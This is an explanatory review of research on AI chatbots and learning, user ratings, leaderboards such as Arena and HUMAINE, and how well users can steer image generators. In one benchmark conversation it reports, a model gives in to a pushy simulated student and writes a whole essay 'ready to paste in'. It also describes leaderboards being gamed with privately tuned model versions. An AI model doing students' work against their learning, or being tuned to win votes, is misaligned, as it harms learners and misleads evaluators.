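Liu and colleagues tested an assistant that gave full answers to anyone who asked. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared that kind of chatbot with one that gave hints instead, among nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. One group practised with an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, and another used the hint-giving version, which had teachers' input. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work.

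During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. On a later test without AI, the plain chatbot's users scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutor's users scored about the same as the control group, as The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm, but the gain in practice did not carry over to the test. Likewise, in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), university students randomly given earlier access to AI help with mathematical proofs got higher homework marks, but their midterm exam scores did not differ significantly from those of other students.

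An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn things they retain without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. On a five-question test taken immediately afterwards without any help, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which scored 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead and, working without AI, wrote better essays than the control group.

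The type of task may explain much of the difference from the other trials. In the fractions trials, the assistant could do what the final problems would require. Contractor and Reyes mostly tested knowledge of the topic. AI took over some of the writing, so students who had it spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, the part of the work that the test covered. More than half of them also asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. The students also had a reason to learn, because their pay depended on their performance.

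How students used the chatbot may matter too. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session but not a week later, while those who used it as a tutor kept their gains. But only 9% of the AI users, about seven people, used it purely to write for them, and nobody assigned them to do so. Studies of work have also had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI later scored substantially worse without it. In another study they cite, an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

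Two other experiments tested more structured forms of help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) reports that access to an AI tutor raised university students' test performance by 0.23 SD compared with a textbook alone. Some of the 334 students had to read on their own before using the tutor. In UK classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compared human tutors working alone with LearnLM, Google's teaching model, whose messages a human tutor checked. Students answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time after help from LearnLM, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The intervals around the two figures overlap, so the advantage is uncertain, and the result is weak evidence about unsupervised chatbots.

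What students do after the first lesson also affects how much they retain. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, gave all students an AI-assisted session and then randomly assigned them to different kinds of practice over seven weeks. Students who had to recall the material at spaced intervals did better on the final test than those who chose how to study with AI. The spaced-recall students also practiced more, so lost practice is again a plausible reason why people who let a model do the work get poor results.

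### Scoring a chatbot's behaviour

A benchmark that predicted the results of these trials would save researchers from repeating them for every new model. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, from the MIT Media Lab and other institutions, comes closest in its aims. It has 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour that a chatbot should or should not show. Under the learning metrics, a chatbot should guide students towards their own solutions and should not do the task for them without any teaching.

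The researchers had a language model write three scenarios for each of the 809 metrics and adapt each scenario for a teenager and an adult. A simulated user then talked with each of ten current models for up to six turns, which produced 48,540 conversations (809 × 3 × 2 × 10). An automatic judge checked each conversation for the behaviour the metric describes. A model passes a positive metric by showing the good behaviour and a negative metric by avoiding the bad one.

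| Area | Pass rate, positive metrics | Pass rate, negative metrics |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Agency here means the user's ability to make their own decisions. Learning had the lowest pass rate of the 14 areas on both kinds of metric. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student insisted, it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in", though it later refused to invent citations.

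The 16.3% score is better evidence of how a model responds to a determined student than of how often students behave that way. The simulated users had instructions to provoke the bad behaviour and to try new tactics if the model resisted. Experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they reviewed. The score therefore does not imply that chatbots undermine learning in five out of six ordinary conversations.

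The judge's verdicts matched those of most human experts in 83.3% of the cases used for comparison. But the experts often disagreed with each other on the four metrics that several of them reviewed, most of all about whether a chatbot had given a learner the right kind of support. This disagreement limits how accurate the judge can be on those metrics.

### Good teaching behaviour and actual learning

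Even a perfect judge would score only the chatbot's behaviour. ImpactBench's creators say that it measures "behavioral proxies for human impact" and that passing a metric does not show that users become better learners. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) likewise separates whether an intervention changes the help students get from whether that change improves their learning. Researchers have mostly studied the first question. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) audited studies of AI tutors and found that many evaluated teaching quality, but few measured human learning and even fewer tested whether it lasted or carried over to new problems.

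The trials with students give some idea of how far behaviour scores could be trusted. ImpactBench's learning metrics would presumably give the hint-giving tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial a higher score than the plain chatbot, and the tutor's users did do better on the later test. But the metrics could not have shown that the tutor was no better than a textbook, because a benchmark has no group of students working without a chatbot. Behaviour scores could also underrate a chatbot. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students used ordinary ChatGPT, and 29% of those in the AI group had it draft text for them. A benchmark that penalises doing students' work might have given it a poor score, yet on average the students with access learned more than those without.

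A chatbot's reply also helps only if the student uses it. A student given a good guiding question can think about it or demand the answer. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) therefore scores real student conversations twice, once for the support the chatbot offered and once for whether the student engaged with that support or bypassed it. Using both scores comes closer to measuring learning than scoring the chatbot alone, but a student can engage with every question and still fail the test.

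The gap between behaviour and learning could widen if developers train models to score well. Many rubrics for AI tutors score each message separately and average the results. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) found that optimising a tutor for such a metric could make the tutoring worse. The worst fault was monotony, which doesn't show up when messages are scored one at a time. A tutor that repeats the highest-scoring kind of message will keep getting high marks, even though the student gets the same exercise over and over.

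To test whether ImpactBench predicts learning, researchers could randomly assign students to models with high and low learning scores and test them a week later without AI. Asking students which model taught them best would be easier but less reliable. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people solved Connect Four puzzles with an assistant and then without one. Those who struggled rated the assistant about as capable and easy to use as the successful solvers did. They also rated their own performance in the assisted round higher than the successful solvers rated theirs, and rated themselves lower only after the assistant was gone.

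## Chatbot ratings: what users judge

The Connect Four players who struggled still thought their assistant was capable, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much it had helped them. Many evaluations rely on such opinions, including satisfaction surveys, in-app ratings and leaderboards built from preference votes. Users can judge some qualities of a chatbot well and others hardly at all. Reading a description of the chatbot beforehand can also shift their ratings without measurably changing the quality of their work. Hiding the models' names, as the best-known public leaderboard does, largely removes this effect, but it doesn't help users judge qualities they can't see.

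### What users can and can't check

| Judgement | Can the user check it during the conversation? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Yes, by reading the reply | The user's own opinion |
| Ease of use | Yes, by using the chatbot | The user's own experience |
| Usefulness | Partly, if the result can be tried at once | Whether the result works |
| Perceived accuracy | Only by knowing the answer or looking it up | An answer key or an expert |
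| Trust | Hardly, since it takes a long record of answers | The error rate over many questions |
| Time saved | No, without also doing the task alone | A timed comparison group |

Users know better than any expert whether they find a reply clear or irritating. They are less able to judge its accuracy, because people who ask a question usually don't know the answer. They may then go by the chatbot's manner, as two participants in the Oxford trial did. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites research by Hosking and colleagues which found that people giving feedback put too little weight on factual errors and favour assertive answers.

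Users find it even harder to judge how much to trust a chatbot. Suppose one chatbot gets 5% of questions wrong and another gets 15% wrong. A user who asks ten questions has a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes from the first (0.95¹⁰) and a 20% chance from the second (0.85¹⁰). Even a user who spots every error therefore can't reliably tell the two apart from ten good answers.

### Time saved on short tasks

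To judge how much time a chatbot saved, people have to imagine doing the task without it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates in three experiments with 2,691 participants. The tasks were small, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or summarising a short text. In the experiment on time, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take them alone and with help from either AI or another person, assigned at random. A sample of 1,001 people then did four tasks each, either alone or with GPT-4o.

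| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted fairly well how long tasks would take without AI. Nearly all of their error was in predicting the time with AI, which was twice what they expected. Composing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had predicted for the whole task. On the easier version of each task, AI users were 10 seconds slower than people working alone. Overall, AI saved 7.5 seconds, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

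Using the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. In another of the experiments, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They also agreed slightly less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers working on much longer tasks also overestimated their speed with AI.

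The chatbot did make the work feel easier in the experiment on time, where AI users reported 0.62 points less effort on a seven-point scale, though people had predicted a reduction of 0.90. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a related study of 1,237 people, also found equal completion times but lower reported effort with AI. The finding on effort is less certain than the one on time, because AI users in the other two experiments by Yu and colleagues reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone. Those participants had chosen whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

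All of the tasks took less than five minutes, and the researchers required everyone in the AI group to send at least one prompt. Writing a prompt takes up a smaller share of a longer task, so AI may still save time on those. But the results suggest that users' reports of saving time are weak evidence unless someone has also timed the work without AI.

### Ratings that follow the description

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tests how much people's ratings of a chatbot depend on what they expect. Questionnaires often count time saved as a sign of usefulness, and one used in this study asks whether the chatbot helped people finish tasks more quickly, although the participants never did the tasks without it.

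The researchers recruited 162 US workers through an online panel and gave each one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Before starting, participants saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third, the oversold group, saw a page about a stronger model from the same family, and the undersold group saw a page about a weaker one.

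Everyone then did three tasks with the chatbot. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Both before and after the tasks, they gave the chatbot one rating for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence.

The landing page affected users' ratings before they had sent any messages. The oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and the undersold group rated theirs at 4.79. After the tasks the gap was smaller, but the oversold group's ratings were still higher. Morabito and colleagues report a significance test for the gap before use but not for the gap that remained, so it is less certain that the gap persisted than their title suggests. However, two thirds of the oversold group were using the weakest model in its family and two thirds of the undersold group were using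 the strongest, so the undersold group's ratings should have been higher if they followed the models' real abilities.

The description also changed how people worked, at least on the task with initials. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, mostly just telling the chatbot to try again. Undersold participants wrote longer messages that built on the chatbot's suggestions, and their final phrases differed more from its wording. The difference between the groups was largest on this task, which could be because it was the most open-ended or because it came last.

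The description of the model didn't measurably change the quality of the results, which GPT-5 scored as an automatic judge. Each step up in the model people used raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which chance could explain (p = 0.28). The published figures imply a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.4, so a modest effect of the description is still possible.

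Morabito and colleagues then looked for factors associated with a change of opinion between the first rating and the last. They ran a separate regression for each predictor and put all the variables on a common scale, so each coefficient can be read like a correlation.

- People whose model had met or exceeded their expectations tended to raise their ratings. The coefficient was 0.47 for usefulness and ease, and 0.50 for intelligence.
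- People who had become more confident that they could do the tasks with the chatbot also raised their ratings, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.36.
- People who had produced better work did not raise their ratings noticeably more than others. The coefficients were −0.01 and 0.11, neither of them statistically significant.

A coefficient of 0.47 means that met expectations account for about 22% (0.47²) of the variation in how much opinions changed. Part of that link comes from the study's design. A participant who had read about a weak model started with low expectations and a low rating, so they could more easily be pleasantly surprised and raise the rating.

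The lack of a link with performance is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the outcome was the change in users' opinions rather than their final opinions. Someone who correctly expected an excellent model, did excellent work with it and rated it highly throughout would count as showing no change. Final ratings could therefore still partly reflect quality.

The quality scores were also noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. GPT-5's scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. With 162 people, a correlation of 0.11 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.26. The data do rule out that changed opinions were linked as strongly to performance as to met expectations.

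### How votes become a ranking

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, which they believe "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Whether that follows depends on how those leaderboards work.

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors can vote for either of the two replies, declare a tie or mark both as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength s. The probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j is

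P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

In an invented example, chatbot A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B (60 ÷ 40), and B is 3 times as strong as C (75 ÷ 25). A is therefore 4.5 times as strong as C (1.5 × 3) and should win about 82% of votes against it (4.5 ÷ 5.5), even though nobody has compared the two.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two chatbots is 400 × log₁₀ of the ratio of their strengths. If C's rating is set at 1,000, B's is 1,191 and A's is 1,261.

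Now suppose that 100 visitors do compare A with C, and A wins only 70 votes. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the program calculates the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. A's rating falls to about 1,188. B's falls 41 points to about 1,150, although none of the new votes involved B. The ratings describe how often voters prefer one chatbot to another, so all three could be giving wrong answers.

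### Whether leaderboards measure expectations

Arena reveals the models' names only after a visitor has voted, and votes on named models don't count towards the ranking. A launch announcement or a famous brand therefore can't affect a vote the way the landing pages affected ratings. Participants in the landing-page experiment also rated one model, which they believed they could identify, instead of comparing two. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding names as a remedy, which Arena already does. Their experiment is good evidence about ratings of named products but does not support their claim about Arena.

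Arena votes allow a more direct test of whether expectations affect ratings when model names are hidden. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. If people's expectations rose as newer models appeared, voters should have become harder to please.

Visitors became harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all 14 pairs that visitors had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters grew harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The rise remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts and for changes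 to the website. They did not have the text of the prompts, so they can't rule out every change in what people asked.

Visitors' choice between the two models hardly changed. In 2024, when they cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, give or take about a quarter of a percentage point a month. Its share did fall during 2023, but there were few votes and few models then. Higher expectations seem to have counted equally against both anonymous replies. Expectations therefore affect how satisfied Arena's visitors are, but there is little sign that they affect which model visitors prefer.

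Even when a chatbot's name is hidden, a regular user might recognise its tone or layout. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that language models judging medical answers favoured their own even without names, and that showing the names slightly reduced the favouritism. The models were probably responding to familiar style. This test doesn't show whether human voters do the same.

Leaderboards also have problems unrelated to users' expectations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a few companies test many private versions of a model and release only the best. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the top rating will be about 15 points too high on average through luck alone. Arena (2026) still allows companies to test several versions, but it now treats the score of a model tested this way as preliminary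 until enough new votes arrive after release, which removes the inflation due to luck.

Companies can still gain an advantage by designing a model to please voters. In April 2025, Arena (formerly LMArena) announced that a version of Meta's Llama 4 on its site had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). It then added the publicly available version and changed its rules. Arena also points out that around 70% of prompts each month are new, so companies can't prepare answers in advance, though they can still learn which tone and length voters like.

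The landing-page experiment applies more directly to surveys in which people rate products by name. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly from technology forums, and found no significant difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. People whose first AI chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. Habit could explain this, but the two groups may also want different things from a chatbot.

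### Separate votes for separate qualities

A single vote can't show whether a person preferred the facts, the tone or the layout. Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, therefore asks people about several qualities for its HUMAINE leaderboard. Petrova and colleagues at Prolific presented the method at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the US and the UK to compare 28 models.

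Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. Participants then chose a winner, or a tie, on task performance, on communication style, on how smoothly the conversation went, and on trust, ethics and safety, before choosing an overall winner. As on Arena, nobody set a task or checked the answers.

Participants declared a tie on trust in 65% of comparisons but on the overall winner in only 10%, so in at least 55% of comparisons they picked an overall winner without seeing any difference in trust. On task performance, people aged 18 to 34 declared a tie 32% of the time and people over 55 did so 39% of the time. By the same subtraction, people in each of these age groups preferred one model overall in at least a fifth of comparisons although they thought both had done the task equally well. Style had far fewer ties, between 17% and 20%.

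The rankings also varied with who voted. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so some of this variation is noise. But noise should affect the other groupings too, so the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference in taste.

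Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall in the user ratings but was 13th at the time on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. Petrova and colleagues take this as a sign of the gap between technical accuracy and human preference. Some of the difference in rank could arise because the two lists don't necessarily rank the same models. But disagreement is not surprising, because the conversations were most often about health, and most people would struggle to recognise a wrong answer on that subject.

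VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's trust score on the HUMAINE leaderboard was 69%, up from 16% for its predecessor. This score is the probability that the model ranks first on trust, not the percentage of people who trusted it. According to Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), an article by the project's team, a statistical model generates many rankings that are consistent with the votes, and the score is the share of those rankings in which a given chatbot comes first.

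A chatbot can have a high probability of ranking first even if its lead is tiny. Suppose 10,000 people compare two chatbots on trust, and 65% declare a tie, 18.5% choose the first and 16.5% choose the second. The probability that the first chatbot is the more trusted one is then more than 99%, although fewer than one person in five chose it. With 1,000 people and the same percentages, the probability would be about 86%. This probability depends on the number of votes and the competition as well as on how much people trust the model.

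The top-ranked model for trust has also changed easily. Grok-3 was slightly ahead in the team's article, which advised caution, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was first in the conference paper. There were many ties, and the article suggests that the leading models may be similarly safe or that trust and safety may not have come up in many of the conversations. In either case, the votes would not show how often a model deserves to be trusted.

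### The case for asking users

Satisfaction matters even when it is unrelated to accuracy. People stop using tools they dislike, and switching chatbots is easy. More than 80% of the users Awan and colleagues surveyed already used at least two. If a chatbot makes a chore feel less tiring but doesn't speed it up, timing the task will show no benefit. The user may still be better off, and the best way to find out is to ask them.

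Some qualities, such as humour and tone, have no correct answer to score against. When three people rated work from the landing-page experiment, their scores had an average correlation of 0.39 for pictures, which they could compare with a target, and only 0.23 for the funny phrases. A benchmark could get more consistent scores from an automatic judge, but those scores would be no more correct. A large vote at least shows how many people prefer each version, and HUMAINE's results by age show that preferences depend on who votes.

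Satisfaction ratings become more informative when researchers separate changes in the product from changes in its users. Morabito and colleagues suggest recording people's expectations before they start. Chen and colleagues propose using unchanged models as a reference. They used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracted that amount from the results for the model of interest. This reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. A company that wants to know whether customers prefer its new assistant to last year's could more simply have the same people try both versions in the same week without telling them which is which.

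## Image generation: whether users can get the picture they want

Asking people which of two pictures they prefer doesn't show whether someone who needs a particular picture can get it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues tested this in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) by asking people to use an image generator to recreate pictures it had already made. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, even though the model could produce every target.

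### What a model can make and what a user gets

Producibility is the quality and range of the outputs a model can generate. Steerability is how well a user with a goal can get a model to produce an output that it is able to produce. Vafa and colleagues separate the two by splitting the user's shortfall from the best possible result into two gaps. In simplified notation,

r(b) − r(u) = [r(b) − r(m)] + [r(m) − r(u)]

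where r is how well a picture meets the user's goal, b is the best possible picture, m is the best picture the model can make, and u is the picture the user ends up with. The term r(b) − r(m) is the producibility gap, which comes from what the model can't make. The term r(m) − r(u) is the steerability gap, which comes from what the model could make but the user doesn't obtain.

In an invented example, a shopkeeper wants a poster of a red bicycle leaning against a blue door and rates pictures out of 10.

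| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible picture | 10 | 10 |
| Best picture the model can make | 9 | 7 |
| Picture the shopkeeper gets | 5 | 6 |
| Producibility gap | 1 | 3 |
| Steerability gap | 4 | 1 |

A benchmark that compares the models' best pictures would rank A above B, 9 to 7, but the shopkeeper is better off with B. The table also shows that A's developer should work on making the model easier to direct, which could gain this user four points, while better picture quality could gain at most one. Many existing measures of generative models focus on producibility and would miss the larger gap.

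### Recreating a model's own pictures

Outside an experiment, researchers don't know exactly what a user wants or the best picture the model could have made. Vafa and colleagues avoided both problems by taking the goal from the model's own output. They had a model generate a picture from a detailed caption, then showed a participant the picture without the caption. Because the model had made that picture, the producibility gap was zero, and any shortfall was due to steerability.

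The study had 277 participants and 554 goal images, two for each person. The 10 models included DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from OpenAI and several versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. Participants described the goal image in words, looked at the result and tried again, for five attempts. Other people then rated how close each attempt came on a 10-point scale and how satisfied they were with it on a four-point scale. The raters also saw copies of the goal image among the attempts, so they knew what a 10 should look like.

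Raters judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Photon-flash, a model from Luma Labs, came closest to the goal on average, and DALL-E 2 did worst. Within a family, larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones.

The researchers also asked raters whether a participant's first prompt better described the goal image or the picture the model made from that prompt. The raters chose the goal image 54% of the time. Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that models fail to follow descriptions even when they could, but accurate but incomplete prompts would produce a similar figure even if the model followed every word. For example, the goal might show a terrier on a beach at sunset. If the participant writes "a brown dog on a beach" and the model draws a labrador there at noon, the prompt fits both pictures equally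 well, so raters would split about evenly. Part of the problem may therefore be missing details, as it was for many patients' messages in the Oxford trial.

Chance also limits how close anyone can get. An image generator starts from random noise set by a number called a seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed. In a further survey, Vafa and colleagues let people choose the seed for eight of the models, and this made no significant difference. However, one of those models has more than four billion seeds, and participants didn't know which one had produced the goal image, so an exact copy is an unrealistic standard. A fairer standard would be how close the model comes to the goal image when given the original caption and new seeds.

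Limiting the range of pictures a model can make can give it a misleadingly good steerability score. When the researchers restricted a version of Stable Diffusion to a single seed, participants came closer to their goals, but the model came less close to reproducing pictures made by other models. Steerability scores should therefore be reported with producibility scores. The two don't always trade off, since DALL-E 3 is more capable than DALL-E 2 and was no harder to steer.

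### Learning or lucky attempts

Participants' best attempts scored 23% higher on average than their first on DreamSim, an automatic measure of how alike two pictures look. They may not have learned to use the model, because picking the best of several attempts raises the score through luck alone. The same thing happens when companies test many versions of a model on Arena and release the best.

To estimate how much of the improvement required no learning, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o the participant's first prompt from each of 100 sessions and asked for more detailed variations, without showing it the goal or any of the generated pictures. The best of four variations, the same number of rewrites as participants had, achieved 52% of the human improvement, and the best of 20 achieved 87%.

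Rewriting without any information about the goal can therefore account for about half of participants' gains. Not all of that half is luck, because GPT-4o was instructed to add detail, which may help in itself. The other half suggests that seeing the goal and the latest result helped, though not very much, given how much 20 blind attempts achieved.

The average score on each attempt is a better guide to learning, because it doesn't pick out the luckiest picture. For the eight models in the seed survey, the average DreamSim score without a choice of seed rose from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth. That rise is about five times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it. People improved on average, but the gain was small enough that more than a third finished with a picture no closer than their first.

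Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on five language models. They gave 62 people a news headline and a restyled version of it, and asked them to instruct a model to turn the original into the restyled version. Raters preferred the last attempt to the first 47% of the time, which is no better than chance, and were very satisfied with fewer than one attempt in five. The task was harder than ordinary writing because participants could not use words that appeared only in the goal headline, while someone who knew which words they wanted would normally just type them.

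### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

Recognising which of two pictures is closer to a goal is much easier than describing the goal in words. Vafa and colleagues therefore built an interface in which the user writes only one prompt. In each of four rounds, the program then offers two variations of the current picture, and the user picks one or keeps the current picture.

To make a variation, the program mixes the noise behind the current picture, z, with fresh noise, ε:

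z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

A small s changes the noise slightly, and s = 1 replaces it completely. The denominator keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. One version of the interface drew variations without any training. For another, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards it earns, to learn how large a change to offer in each round. During this training, a program that always picked the closer picture replaced the user.

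A study of 500 people compared these methods with ordinary prompting, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the average gain in DreamSim score from the first picture to the last and the share of sessions in which the score improved.

| Method | General pictures: gain | Improved | Tile patterns: gain | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing pictures | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
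| Choosing pictures, trained suggestions | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

For both kinds of picture, users improved on their first picture by more than twice as much with trained suggestions as with prompting. This factor measures the improvement, not how close the final pictures were. The exact factor is uncertain, because the gain from prompting on general pictures, 0.025, has a standard error of 0.010. Even so, the result is direct evidence of a steerability gap. The model and the way people made their first picture were the same in every condition, so the model could have produced closer pictures for the people who kept rewriting their prompts.

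The comparison favours the new interface in one respect. People choosing pictures could keep a good one until the end, but people rewriting prompts were scored on their fifth attempt even if their third was better. Letting the prompt rewriters submit their favourite picture would have been fairer and would probably have narrowed the difference.

### How people changed their prompts for a better model

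Users can also adapt when a developer releases a more capable model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2024) measured how much this matters in a December 2023 experiment, when DALL-E 3 was new. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of DALL-E 3, without telling them which model they had. Each person had up to 25 minutes and at least 10 attempts to copy one of 15 pictures, such as a business photograph or a graphic design. Participants earned $4, and the top fifth earned another $8.

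The researchers generated 10 images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, which removed much of the luck in any single picture. They scored similarity with CLIP, a neural network that compares the content of images. According to earlier research cited in *CLPIPS* (2026), standard similarity measures match human judgement only moderately well on this kind of task, but Jahani and colleagues got consistent results using DreamSim.

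People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2 (95% interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the difference grew over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the prompts in both groups, so the extra words were not padding. People using DALL-E 3 were also more likely to build on their previous prompt instead of starting again.

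The researchers ran each group's prompts on both models to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts. The table gives the average similarity relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity, and "old" and "new" stand for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 and their users' prompts, the total gain splits into

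Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

Changing the model but keeping the same prompts accounts for 0.0084, or 51% of the gain, and changing the prompts on the new model accounts for the other 49%. This split is imprecise because the estimate for the prompts has a p-value of 0.024, which implies an interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015. The changed prompts could therefore explain a small part of the gain or most of it.

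If a benchmark's makers wrote its fixed prompts with DALL-E 2 in mind, it would record a gain of 0.0084 for DALL-E 3 and miss the half of the improvement that came from users changing how they wrote prompts. People who had learned what DALL-E 2 could draw had little reason to include details it would ignore, so their prompts contained no extra details for DALL-E 3 to draw.

Prompts written for the newer model would give a different answer. In the table, the DALL-E 3 users' prompts score 0.0144 higher on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, close to the full gain of 0.0164. These longer prompts made no significant difference to DALL-E 2's scores (p = 0.56). The size of the error therefore depends on when the prompts were written. Benchmark makers could reduce it by collecting new prompts from people who have practised with each new model, but the prompt set would no longer be fixed, and they would have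 to rerun the older models.

Automatically rewriting prompts didn't substitute for practice. In the remaining group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3, without the participant knowing. The rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58% (interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details that were not in the target or slightly changed the participant's meaning.

This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that blind rewriting achieved half of the human improvement, but the two studies scored rewrites differently. Vafa and colleagues counted only the best of several rewrites, so bad ones didn't lower the score, whereas Jahani and colleagues applied a rewrite to every prompt and averaged the results. An automatic rewrite can be useful if the user can reject it, but harmful if the program imposes it.

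The pictures in this experiment came from photo and design websites, not from the models. The results therefore do not show how much of DALL-E 3's advantage was due to better producibility and how much to better steerability.

### Copying and creating

Both experiments asked people to copy a picture, which few people use an image generator to do. Copying gives researchers a known goal, so they can score the result without relying on the participant's opinion. But a person making a birthday card may have only a rough idea and be delighted by a detail they hadn't thought of, so a low similarity score would exaggerate the problem. Copying may also be easier than ordinary use, because participants can look at the picture while describing it, whereas someone with a picture in mind may not have decided what is in the background.

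*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used more open tasks, such as designing an ideal room. Some participants used a system that asked questions about what they wanted. Their ratings of how well the process and result matched their intentions were about 0.8 to 1.0 points higher on each measure than the comparison group's. Ratings were the natural way to judge success without a target picture, but these have the same weakness as other satisfaction ratings. Answering questions may have made people feel better understood, or changed what they wanted to match what the system offered.

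### Newer models that edit through conversation

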